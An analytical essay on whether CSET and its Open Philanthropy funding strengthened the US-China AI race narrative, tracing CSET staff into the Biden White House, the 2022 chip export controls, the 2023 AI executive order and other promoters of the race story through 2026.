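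Toner also said the competition "was never about AI". When she entered the field around 2017, AI researchers would explain to her why AI was not a race. She thought they were missing the point, because the national security establishment was already turning towards competition with China and saw AI as one small part of it. She added that AI companies now use the rivalry to argue for faster data centre permits and against regulation. Her account implies that CSET joined a competition others had already started, which is a convenient position for its director. But according to Wiblin's summary of another 2025 interview, Toner said that CSET was influential in the analysis behind the chip controls, and that the strategy had since become muddled.

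Schneider's theory is that CSET exists only because of Matheny. He said the security risks of China's AI growth were "completely off the radar for these funders" until someone they trusted persuaded them. Consistent with this, Muehlhauser said the concept for CSET came from Matheny, and Open Philanthropy's 2019 explanation of the grant mentioned China only in staff biographies. If Schneider is right, the foundation backed a director who made China a central subject, but it did not itself set out to oppose China.

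"Off the radar" is probably too strong. Schneider recalled people asking him whether talking about competition with China would accelerate the race, a worry he dismissed. He did not say who they were, but people who ask that question have thought about China and are wary of the subject. Schneider is also not a neutral witness, because he spent years arguing that competition with China mattered.

### The opposite accusation

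On the American right, James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, which campaigns for lower taxes, accuses effective altruists of helping Beijing. In *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race*, he compares them to hippies who wanted to disarm in the face of the Soviet Union. He says they have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on think tanks and policy fellows, and that the licensing and oversight they want would hold back American companies while China surges ahead.

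Erwin offers no evidence that anyone wants China to win, and his article does not mention export controls. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, also a critical article, reports that many effective altruists support restricting chip sales to China, which seems at odds with wanting China to win. Erwin's more serious claim is about the effects of domestic rules, which could slow American firms whatever their supporters intended.

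Jacobin accuses the same movement of stoking hostility to China. The two criticisms don't show that CSET is moderate, because they concern different policies. Someone who wanted very strict chip controls and very strict rules for American developers would anger both critics. Erwin's article is also poor evidence of how the right sees CSET, because it doesn't name the center.

Criticism from both sides would also be common whether or not a think tank was fair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of balanced think tanks and 70% of biased ones attract it. A reader who began with even odds that CSET was balanced should then raise that probability only to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7), or about 53%.

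Even if Erwin is entirely wrong about what effective altruists want, CSET's reports could still have done harm by helping officials who were determined to outpace China.

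## How CSET staff and ideas reached the Biden White House

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. By then CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, and three of its authors, Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan, had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. Critics who blame Open Philanthropy for worsening the rivalry with China rely heavily on these export controls as evidence.

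### From CSET to the National Security Council

CSET staff made the case for controlling hardware before Joe Biden took office. In the summer of 2020, Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. That September, Matheny asked the House Budget Committee for multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment.

Some of the evidence behind this view came from AI companies. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan credits two developments of 2020. One was a paper on "scaling laws", by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic, that measured how AI systems improve as developers use more computing power. The other was the release of OpenAI's GPT-3, which suggested that large investments in computing would be worthwhile. Anyone following the field closely could have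 drawn the same conclusion, but few people in government were following it closely.

The National Security Commission on AI also wanted the United States to stay ahead in chips. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Matheny was one of its 15 members. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that a rival with better chips "could gain the upper hand in every domain of warfare", and recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China. Matheny also belonged to CSET, so the commission was not fully independent of it. But the commission's position shows that concern about Chinese chips already had powerful backers outside the centre.

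Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, set up a directorate for technology and national security, which Chhabra ran. Khan joined the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, in April 2021. Buchanan recalls a small group at the White House convinced that computing power mattered: Chhabra, Khan, Chris McGuire, Teddy Collins and himself. Buchanan doesn't include Matheny in this group, but remembers him asking whether ten other technologies offered similar leverage. Matheny left in July 2022 to run RAND, a large research organisation, three months before the rule came out.

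The group needed Sullivan's support. In *Jake Sullivan*, a 2025 ChinaTalk interview, Sullivan says he had believed from the start that competition with China was a defining feature of world politics. He also says staff kept pressing him on long-term projects, including chip controls, during the wars and other crises of those years. Buchanan says Sullivan gave the group "a lot of rope" when few senior people cared about AI.

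Even so, getting agreement across the government took until 2022. At one meeting, a colleague told "Professor Buchanan" that he had worked out the theory but they were dealing with practice. Buchanan now agrees that the theory was the easier part, and says many of the group had written about it in 2019 and 2020.

### What the rule covered

At the end of August 2022, before it published the full rule, the government told Nvidia and AMD to stop selling their best AI chips to China without a licence. On 16 September Sullivan announced a change of policy. The United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in important technologies, but for advanced chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

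The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, issued the rule of 7 October. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the rule used four chokepoints at once, restricting AI chips, the software for designing them, the machines for making them, and the components China would need to build such machines itself. Exporters could apply for licences, but the bureau would normally refuse them. The report, funded by Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisation Schmidt Futures, calls the policy "strangling with an intent to kill" and is mostly favourable to it.

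The ban on chips applied only to those that could perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or faster. The data speed requirement was meant to cover chips for data centres, where thousands of them work together to train AI, while exempting chips for games consoles. The ban applied to chips made anywhere in the world with American technology.

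The limits on equipment were meant to stop China from making logic chips, which do the calculations, at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, and the rule had similar limits for memory chips. It also barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese factories without a licence, even by repairing machines the factories already owned. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, expected this restriction to do outsized damage because it affected factories already in operation. Kevin Wolf was a nonresident fellow at CSET and had run export controls at the Commerce Department under President Obama.

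Nvidia soon designed chips for Chinese customers that avoided the limits, first the A800, which exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, and later the H800, at 300. In October 2023 the bureau banned both. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that the new rule dropped the limit on connection speed and added one on performance density, which is a chip's processing power relative to its area. The rule covered some chips with only a third of the processing power set by the earlier threshold. The bureau also extended the restrictions to 43 more countries to make smuggling harder.

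The 2024 update restricted high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to AI processors quickly. It also covered more chipmaking equipment built outside the United States and added 140 companies to the Entity List. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he would have liked to use the density test in 2022 and to restrict this memory sooner. He saw the later rules as fixing mistakes in a policy he still thought was right.

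### Weapons in public and language models in private

The official reasons for the controls were mainly military. In its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it was restricting chips "used in military applications". *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), a summary in a journal of international law, quotes the rule's longer explanation. Officials feared that China would use advanced computing to design nuclear weapons, speed up military decisions, run autonomous weapons and monitor its own citizens. The rule also mentioned hypersonic missiles.

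Concern about AI companies' most advanced systems was also part of the reasoning, and officials were partly open about this. A week before the rule came out, Chhabra was asked about the letters to Nvidia at an event recorded in Brookings' *Global China* (2022). He said the government was concerned about what some countries might do with large language models, and about weapons development.

Three years later, in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he was more direct about which mattered more. He said that language models had been "a big focus" in 2022, and that weapons and nuclear modelling were simply the easiest reasons for people to understand. He added that such work used these chips, but not on a scale that export controls would really affect.

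If so few of the chips went to weapons laboratories, a ban on sales to every Chinese company makes little sense as a way to stop weapons design and much more sense as a way to slow Chinese AI in general.

Buchanan gives the official reasons more weight. He says everything in the public justification was true and that the controls would be sensible even to someone who didn't believe in AGI. But he and his colleagues were also preparing for much more powerful AI. He told the journalist Ezra Klein, in an interview quoted in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, that they were "building a foundation for something that was coming" after their time in office.

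These accounts show that expectations about advanced AI shaped the policy, but not that officials accepted the full race-to-AGI narrative. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he would never advise a country to bet its whole future on superintelligence, though he called preeminence in AI a very important goal. That goal reflects the competition narrative, which Sullivan made official doctrine for advanced chips when he called for the largest possible lead.

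### Further than CSET had advised

CSET's early reports had recommended withholding chipmaking machines from China while selling chips to most private Chinese buyers. The October rule, which former CSET staff helped to make, withheld both.

One likely reason is that officials no longer believed they could tell military buyers in China from civilian ones. According to CSIS, the Obama administration stopped Intel in 2015 from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, but the centres bought them anyway through shell companies. Beijing was also pushing commercial firms to share technology with the armed forces. CSIS concluded that the Biden administration saw a complete ban as the only realistic way to keep the chips from China's military. In his 2019 letter, however, Matheny had warned that restrictions on Intel had helped China's own chip industry.

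Chhabra's views seem to have moved away from the reports too. He co-wrote *Agile Alliances*, which favoured keeping China dependent on imported AI chips. By 2025 he was challenging ChinaTalk's host to name any industry in which keeping China "addicted" to American technology had worked. He said China usually bought a technology until it could make its own, then pushed out the American supplier. He did not say when he reached this view, so it may have come after the rule.

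Buchanan says his own position was "always maximalist", which would mean he wanted a tougher policy than CSET's semiconductor reports recommended. His account doesn't fit Habryka's theory that Washington makes newcomers more hawkish, though people often remember their past opinions as closer to their present ones than they were.

The policy also went beyond the advice of the AI commission, whose members had wanted a lead of at least two generations. Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough. None of the CSET publications discussed earlier calls for an unlimited lead, so the most aggressive part of the new doctrine probably came from inside the administration.

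The administration followed CSET's advice more closely on equipment. Khan had wanted the countries that make the machines to control them together. According to Rasser and Wolf, White House officials began discussing this with the Dutch and Japanese governments at the time of Biden's inauguration. After nearly two years of talks without an agreement, the administration restricted American machines on its own, but only those without a foreign substitute. It could have claimed authority over foreign-made machines, as it did over foreign-made chips, but Sullivan says the administration generally preferred negotiating with allies to coercing them. The Netherlands agreed to new restrictions in March 2023.

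Sullivan also had to balance interests that a think tank could leave to others. He told ChinaTalk that he worried about Chinese retaliation, wanted to keep ordinary commercial trade going and had to win over allies, companies and other parts of the government. Nvidia opposed the controls. Alan Estevez, who ran the Commerce Department bureau that wrote and enforced the rule, also worked to persuade allies. Neither man was a CSET alumnus, although Estevez joined the centre's advisory board after leaving government.

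### Did CSET direct the controls?

Jacob Davis, a writer for the socialist magazine Jacobin, has made the strongest published claim about CSET's role. In his 2023 article *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, he wrote that longtermists had been "key players" in the decision. Longtermists believe that improving the distant future is a moral priority, which leads many of them to worry about AI catastrophe. He went further in 2024, writing in Jacobin that the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET. His evidence was that people in relevant White House jobs had written for CSET in favour of such controls.

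Buchanan has confirmed the claim that CSET's former staff were key players, at least for himself, Chhabra and Khan. It is less clear whether they were longtermists. Matheny, CSET's founder, had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, but a job at CSET does not show that someone shared his worries. Toner has said that most of her team in 2025 was not convinced that AGI was near.

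The claim that CSET directed the policy is much weaker. The centre would have needed some continuing control over people who had left it for government, and nobody has produced evidence of that. If the centre had been in charge, the rule should also have looked more like CSET's advice.

That doesn't settle whether the rule would have happened without CSET. CSET's ideas may have been necessary, its people may have been necessary but not its papers, or the government may have done much the same without either. The table compares what we would expect to see in each case with what happened.

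| What happened | If CSET's ideas were necessary | If only its people were | If neither was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the five officials Buchanan names had been at CSET | Expected | Expected | Surprising |
| The chip limits were aimed at AI data centres, before ChatGPT | Expected | Expected | Somewhat surprising |
| The equipment limits for logic chips began at 16 or 14 nanometres | Expected | Possible | Possible |
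| The rule banned sales of the best AI chips to all Chinese buyers | Surprising | Possible | Possible |
| Trump officials had already pressed the Dutch to block a machine sale to China | Possible | Possible | Expected |
| Both parties in Congress welcomed the rule | Possible | Possible | Expected |

The 16-nanometre cut-off in the limits on equipment is only weak evidence of Khan's influence, although it was one of those he had suggested in 2021. Manufacturers switch from flat transistors to three-dimensional ones at roughly this point, and the two types need different machines. An engineer who had never read Khan might well have chosen the same cut-off.

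The limits on chips are better evidence that personnel mattered. The rule restricted chips based on how fast they could exchange data, because the people who wrote it understood that training AI requires many chips working together. Nvidia soon showed that the design was flawed, but they had understood this weeks before ChatGPT made AI a major political issue. An official who simply wanted to be tough on China could have blacklisted more Chinese companies, as the Trump administration had done.

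There is also good evidence that some controls would have come without CSET, which was founded in 2019. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* cites a 2016 report in which the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy warned that losing leadership in semiconductors would "severely compromise" national security. The Trump administration later restricted sales to Huawei and to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Sullivan says in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* that Trump's team started the technology restrictions and Biden's built them into a full strategy. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that Republicans in Congress wanted to go further than the October rule.

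But politicians who applauded the chip controls would not necessarily have thought of them, or known which chips to restrict. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that technical knowledge gives officials and think tanks unusual influence over chip policy because the supply chain is complicated. If he is right, political support made controls likely, and a few specialists had a large effect on their timing and design.

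The second possibility therefore fits the evidence best, with one qualification. Without CSET's people, the US would probably have tightened some controls on Chinese chipmaking but not banned AI chip exports to China as early as October 2022. CSET's papers may have helped those people get their jobs and prepare their arguments. But the decision to cut off private Chinese buyers cannot have come from the papers, which advised against it.

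Chhabra and Buchanan might have reached the White House with similar views even if CSET had never opened. Chhabra was also a former Brookings scholar, and Buchanan says he became interested in AI around 2014 or 2015. Khan is the best evidence that the centre had an effect, because he did his detailed published work on chip controls there and then took a job helping to make them. Buchanan also gives Khan and Chhabra much of the credit for the White House's work on the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that provided $52.7 billion for American chip research, manufacturing and training.

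Most of this evidence comes from people with a reason to stress their own importance, and some also have a financial interest in the subject. Chhabra now leads national security policy at Anthropic, which campaigns for strict chip controls and competes with Chinese developers. Buchanan teaches at Johns Hopkins University and advises Anthropic and other AI companies. Records of the internal debate, especially early drafts of the rule and the advice Sullivan received, would be far better evidence. If career staff at the Commerce Department had proposed a similar chip ban in early 2021, the case for CSET's influence would be much weaker.

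### The executive order on AI safety

Defenders of the grants hoped that CSET would also bring concern about AI accidents into government. Buchanan's later work is the clearest evidence that a CSET author did so. He became the White House special adviser on AI and worked on safety measures that Biden put into an executive order in October 2023.

The order used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers of very powerful AI systems tell the government about their training plans and the results of their safety tests. It covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, because of the danger that someone might use them to design a pathogen. Companies also had to report computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ calculations per second. At full speed, a cluster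 of that size would take this long to reach the main threshold:

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real clusters run well below their maximum. At 40% of it, training would take about 29 days.

These thresholds rest on the same idea as the chip controls, that governments can identify the most capable AI by its computing power. In 2021 Khan proposed tracking large purchases of chips and cloud computing to find developers who might be careless about safety. Biden's order told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained certain large models. This closely resembles Khan's proposal, but by 2023 many others working on AI governance were recommending similar thresholds.

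The order also told agencies to speed up visas for people coming to work on or study AI. At Brookings a year earlier, Chhabra had made the case for attracting foreign talent, which he called "America's superpower". He cited research showing that most foreign students with doctorates in critical fields stayed in the country. He didn't say whose research it was, but CSET's researchers had reported the same pattern and used it to argue for easier immigration. On immigration, both the centre's research and the government's policy made Washington more open to foreigners, including Chinese scientists.

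The safety rules required little of companies. Buchanan says one chief executive estimated the work at about one employee-day a year. The order required developers to report their test results, but not to pass a test before releasing a model. Still, the US government had never before required such reports from the developers of the most powerful AI.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, after it had lasted less than 15 months. The chip controls survived the change of government, although his administration later approved some chip sales that they would have blocked. CSET alumni had worked on both policies. The chip controls, which fitted the competition narrative, had a better chance of lasting than the safety policy because they had support from both parties.

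Safety and competition can support each other if a country uses its lead to spend more time on testing. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the best defence of the chip controls is that they buy time, and that the United States would get "zero points" if it wasted that time. But he went on to emphasise using it to get the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI before their Chinese counterparts did.

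## Who else promoted the idea of an AI race with China

By the time Trump revoked Biden's AI safety order, both parties assumed the United States had to stay ahead of China in AI. Many people besides CSET's staff had told them this, some since 2017. The more of this they would have said without Open Philanthropy's funding, the less that funding can have strengthened the competition narrative.

### The idea before CSET

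In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and to build an AI industry worth $150 billion. The council wrote openly about competition, saying China should "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in a passage quoted in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). American defence circles noticed immediately. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as important as the space race, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

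Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is Transformer's main funder. It also funds the Tarbell Center, where the article's author is a resident journalist. The article discloses both facts. It also names CSET among the groups that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking, so it does not simply protect the funder. It draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, one of whom edits Transformer. That paper is dated April 2026, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* still cited it as unpublished in October.

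The race-to-AGI narrative is as old as the milder version. In 2017, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" as he argued for billions of dollars in public money for OpenAI. Transformer's source for this is the New Yorker, which also reported that one official later decided the warning was just a sales pitch.

Facebook used the milder version to resist regulation. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. A news photographer captured his private notes, which included the words "break up strengthens Chinese companies". AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, quotes the notes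 in *US-China AI Race* (2023).

The link between AI, chips and rivalry with China also predates CSET. In March 2018, *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that machine learning would become a flashpoint in US-China competition over semiconductors. It pointed out that China's State Council had blamed the country's lag in AI partly on a lack of high-end chips.

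Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) wrote in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that the rhetoric of an AI race was becoming more common and could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. Open Philanthropy could therefore have come across this argument before it made its first grant to CSET.

By July 2019, when CSET was six months old, the idea of an AI race with China had reached a presidential debate. Pete Buttigieg, then the mayor of South Bend, Indiana, said China could soon "run circles around us in artificial intelligence". The Intercept (2019) mocked the spread of this fear from think tanks to politicians, and quoted the business professor Amy Webb: "We are being outspent. We are being out-researched." CSET's study of Chinese spending, published later that year, gave good reason to doubt that the US was being outspent.

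The measures against Huawei show that the US government was willing to cut off a Chinese company's access to chips without citing AI. The Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 over alleged violations of sanctions on Iran. When it extended the restrictions to foreign-made chips in 2020, it said it was closing a gap in them. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes restrictions on individual firms as the first stage of a policy that later widened to the whole semiconductor sector. CSET was only four months old when the first Huawei measure was announced. Flynn's report on export controls appeared three months before the 2020 change, but it was mainly about chipmaking equipment, and the government's stated reasons for the change did not draw on it.

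CSET therefore did not invent the competition or race-to-AGI narratives. In 2019, Washington still lacked a detailed account of which chips and machines mattered for AI and which countries could withhold them.

### What each promoter wanted

The best-known promoters agreed that the United States had to beat China, but they asked for different things.

| Promoter | Version of the story | What they wanted |
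|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt's organisations | Competition | More federal spending on AI, and closer ties between the Pentagon and technology companies |
| Palantir and Scale AI | Competition | A bigger role for AI in the military |
| Meta, formerly Facebook | Competition | No break-up of the company, and light regulation |
| OpenAI | Race to AGI | Government money in 2017, and by 2025 faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules |
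| Anthropic | Race to AGI | Tighter controls on chip exports |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Race to AGI | A trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy |
| US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Race to AGI | A government programme to acquire AGI |

Schmidt did the most to create a lasting institution to promote the competition narrative. The National Security Commission on AI, which he chaired, called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. It closed in October 2021. That same month, he and Ylli Bajraktari, who had led it with him, founded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project. AI Now Institute says the two bodies have the same goals. The successor explicitly modelled itself on a Cold War study project and warned that the United States was close to giving up its lead.

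Palantir and Scale AI sell AI to the armed forces, so they stood to profit if the military feared China. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said that either "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's budget request for AI grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won a $249 million deal in 2022. The timing alone does not show that talk of a race won them these contracts, since the Pentagon had other reasons to buy software.

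Wang's figure also fits poorly with CSET's estimates of Chinese spending. Those estimates were for 2018 and 2020, and China could have pulled ahead later, but a lawmaker who knew about them would have had reason to question Wang's figure.

OpenAI changed its requests but kept making much the same argument. In its 2025 comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, the company mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

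Anthropic's position is closest to that of CSET's semiconductor reports. In a 2024 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente" of democracies that would develop AI quickly while denying rivals the chips they needed. Authoritarian countries could then become democracies and share in the economic benefits, or face a coalition with a stronger, AI-equipped military. Amodei credited the strategy to a draft from RAND, a think tank that Matheny ran and Open Philanthropy helped to fund. Anthropic thus made famous an argument that came from a think tank with the foundation's support, but from RAND rather than CSET.

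Aschenbrenner made a similar case in *Situational Awareness* the same year, writing that "the free world's very survival is at stake". Shortly afterwards he launched a fund that invests in energy companies, chips and data centres, which would all profit from the expansion he recommended. Transformer values the fund at more than $1.5 billion. He may still believe his argument, since people often invest in what they expect to happen.

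The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had been warning Congress about China since 2000, so its view of China as a rival did not originate with CSET. When the commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024, Jacob Helberg, a commission member and adviser to Palantir chief executive Alex Karp, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The commission's report of nearly 800 pages mentioned AGI only a handful of times, all in the recommendations, and contained no evidence for his claim. Dickens found no clear call for an arms race in CSET's two statements to the commission.

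Some of these promoters also had links to Open Philanthropy. The foundation had given OpenAI $30 million, and its former head, Karnofsky, joined Anthropic in 2025. Open Philanthropy also funded the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Comparing CSET with these groups helps show what would have happened without CSET, but because of these links it is a poorer guide to what would have happened without the foundation's money. Palantir, Scale AI and Meta are better guides to the latter because they did not depend on its grants. They would very probably have talked about China just as much if Open Philanthropy had never worked on AI.

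### The race as an argument against regulation

Technology companies kept using Zuckerberg's argument after 2018. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, said that Americans worried about the power of Chinese companies and that nobody was going to break those companies up. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that several competition bills in Congress threatened national security. Twelve former senior defence officials signed a letter making a similar case. According to AI Now Institute, Politico then found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

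The US Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument against a federal privacy bill, saying it could hurt American companies in a "global race with China". AI Now answers that China has a growing body of data protection law and has been tougher on its own tech giants, including Alibaba and Tencent. This is evidence against the idea that China leaves its companies unregulated, though it doesn't show that Chinese rules protect people well. The industry's argument did not always work, as the Biden administration rejected its reasoning in a July 2021 order on competition.

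It had more success once chatbots made AI a major subject in Congress. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses linked American values to unrestricted AI development, and several senators then did the same. This suggests that the companies were persuading the senators, though some may have already held that view.

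In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety. According to the site, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race in 2025, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead. Leading the Future, a political fund that Andreessen Horowitz launched with OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured AI development.

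President Trump made the argument too. In November 2025 he urged Congress to override state AI laws, through the annual defence bill if necessary, so that "nobody will ever be able to compete with America", Quartz reported. That month Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race.

CSET's staff mostly opposed this argument, both in Toner's 2023 article and in the 2025 dispute over state AI laws. The companies had been using it since before CSET existed. CSET therefore deserves less blame for this than for any other part of the story, although readers could take from its reports the premise that America must stay ahead and ignore its advice about rules.

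### After January 2025

The officials who had designed the chip controls left when the government changed in January 2025. If they had controlled the race story, it should then have faded or at least stayed tied to their policy.

Biden's senior officials had certainly believed in the race. Two Axios reporters wrote that month that every private background conversation with them had come back to China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the reporters as writing that every move was "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI ...". This was the reporters' summary, and probably a colourful one, but it fits what Buchanan and Chhabra have said since.

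Talk of an AI race continued under Trump. The day after his inauguration, Wang published a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". DeepSeek had released its R1 model the day before, and David Sacks, the new White House adviser on AI, said it showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's safety order. In July the administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the claim that the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI. The plan called for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state rules, building data centres faster and buying more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) criticises the plan for treating AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single winner.

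On chips, however, the administration let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip less powerful than Nvidia's best, and planned to take 15% of the revenue. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that this angered security experts in Washington. Company leaders also disagreed with each other. In Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Amodei says that selling such chips to China is "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, supported controls on the most advanced chips but wanted American technology to spread around the world.

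The Trump administration meant something different by the AI race than the Biden administration had. Many of Biden's advisers worried about which country would reach AGI first, a fairly natural reason to withhold chips from China. Several of Trump's advisers did not expect AGI soon, and one of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". For Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell chips. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke draw the same contrast in The Wire China, but add that the Trump administration still described the race as one that only one side could win.

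This is good evidence that neither CSET nor its former staff controlled the narrative by 2025. They had tied it to export controls, but their successors tied it to exports. Those in power and the companies closest to them decided what "winning" meant. Sacks was an investor in Palantir and Meta, Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had worked at Scale AI.

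But the test is much weaker evidence of who made the narrative strong in the first place. Trump's officials may have found it useful partly because Biden's administration had spent four years making it official policy, with help from former CSET staff. DeepSeek's success also gave the new government another reason to talk about China, so the narrative might have revived even if it had been fading. And if CSET did strengthen the general belief in a race, it could not stop others from using that belief for purposes it opposed.

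The race story's original promoters later moved even further away from it. In September 2026 Amodei said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that the president responded the next day that "whoever wins AI wins". He was using competition with China to reject a slowdown supported by Altman, who nine years earlier had cited a Chinese AGI project when asking for government money. Not every company had changed its message. In August 2026 Zuckerberg had written about the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

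Some who described AI as a race with China were still open to safety measures. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would set up a protocol on AI safety, but that this was possible only because the United States was ahead, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026). The Next Web reported that Trump discussed AI guardrails and sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chip on his trip to Beijing that week. He had become more open to rules by November, when he said in an interview "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) and Reuters.

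### Did CSET make the idea respectable?

CSET may still have mattered by giving evidence and respectability to an idea that others also promoted. Officials know that a company warning about China usually has something to sell. The intelligence official who heard Altman's story in 2017 eventually dismissed it for that reason. CSET was part of a university, had its own data and sold no product, so its reports could persuade people who ignored the companies.

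The case is strongest on chips. Transformer cites a Wired report that traced the key work on the export controls to people who had overlapped at CSET and in the White House science office. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* credits a wider group, the supporters of "compute governance", the idea of controlling AI by controlling computing power. It says Sullivan set the stage for their measures in autumn 2022 by linking advanced computing with national security. Both accounts suggest that specialists turned a general fear of China into a specific policy, which companies such as Palantir and Meta had not tried to do.

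Their reasoning has since become common in arguments about the AI race. At a congressional hearing in 2026, Dmitri Alperovitch, who founded a Washington think tank, said that "we are in a race" and that computing power was the most important input to winning it. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes him predicting that whoever has the best models and infrastructure will probably win the 21st century. Buchanan had argued six years earlier, in his CSET paper on the AI triad, that computing power was central to national security. But by 2026 many people had learned the importance of computing power from AI companies' own results, so Alperovitch may not have learned it from CSET.

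CSET may also have lent respectability to the stronger claim that China is racing to build AGI. The commission that proposed a Manhattan Project offered no evidence of such a race, and Beijing's main plans contain little. According to Transformer, China's AI+ Initiative, its broadest AI strategy, never mentions AGI, and the five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" towards it. Hannas's team at CSET has collected the kind of documents that believers in a race had lacked. Its 2025 reports came after the commission's proposal, so they could have reinforced the race-to-AGI narrative but not started it.

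Other studies disagree about how much think tanks matter. He and Heeks, who reviewed the literature on an "AI cold war", conclude that governments and policy commentators largely drive the idea by treating AI as a matter of national security. CSET is one of those policy commentators. AI Now puts more of the blame on technology companies and the military establishment. Among the loudest voices, it names Schmidt's organisations, Facebook and several lobby groups, but not CSET.

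Counting how often people use race language could help settle this, and CSET itself produced the largest count. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched more than seven million news articles from 2012 to 2020 for descriptions of AI as a competition, killer robots, an economic gold rush or a threat to jobs, and found that competition was the most common. Only two of those nine years came after CSET opened, so the finding mostly describes coverage from before CSET could have influenced it. The study came out three months before Open Philanthropy renewed its grant to CSET, so the foundation could have learned from its own grantee how common such language was.

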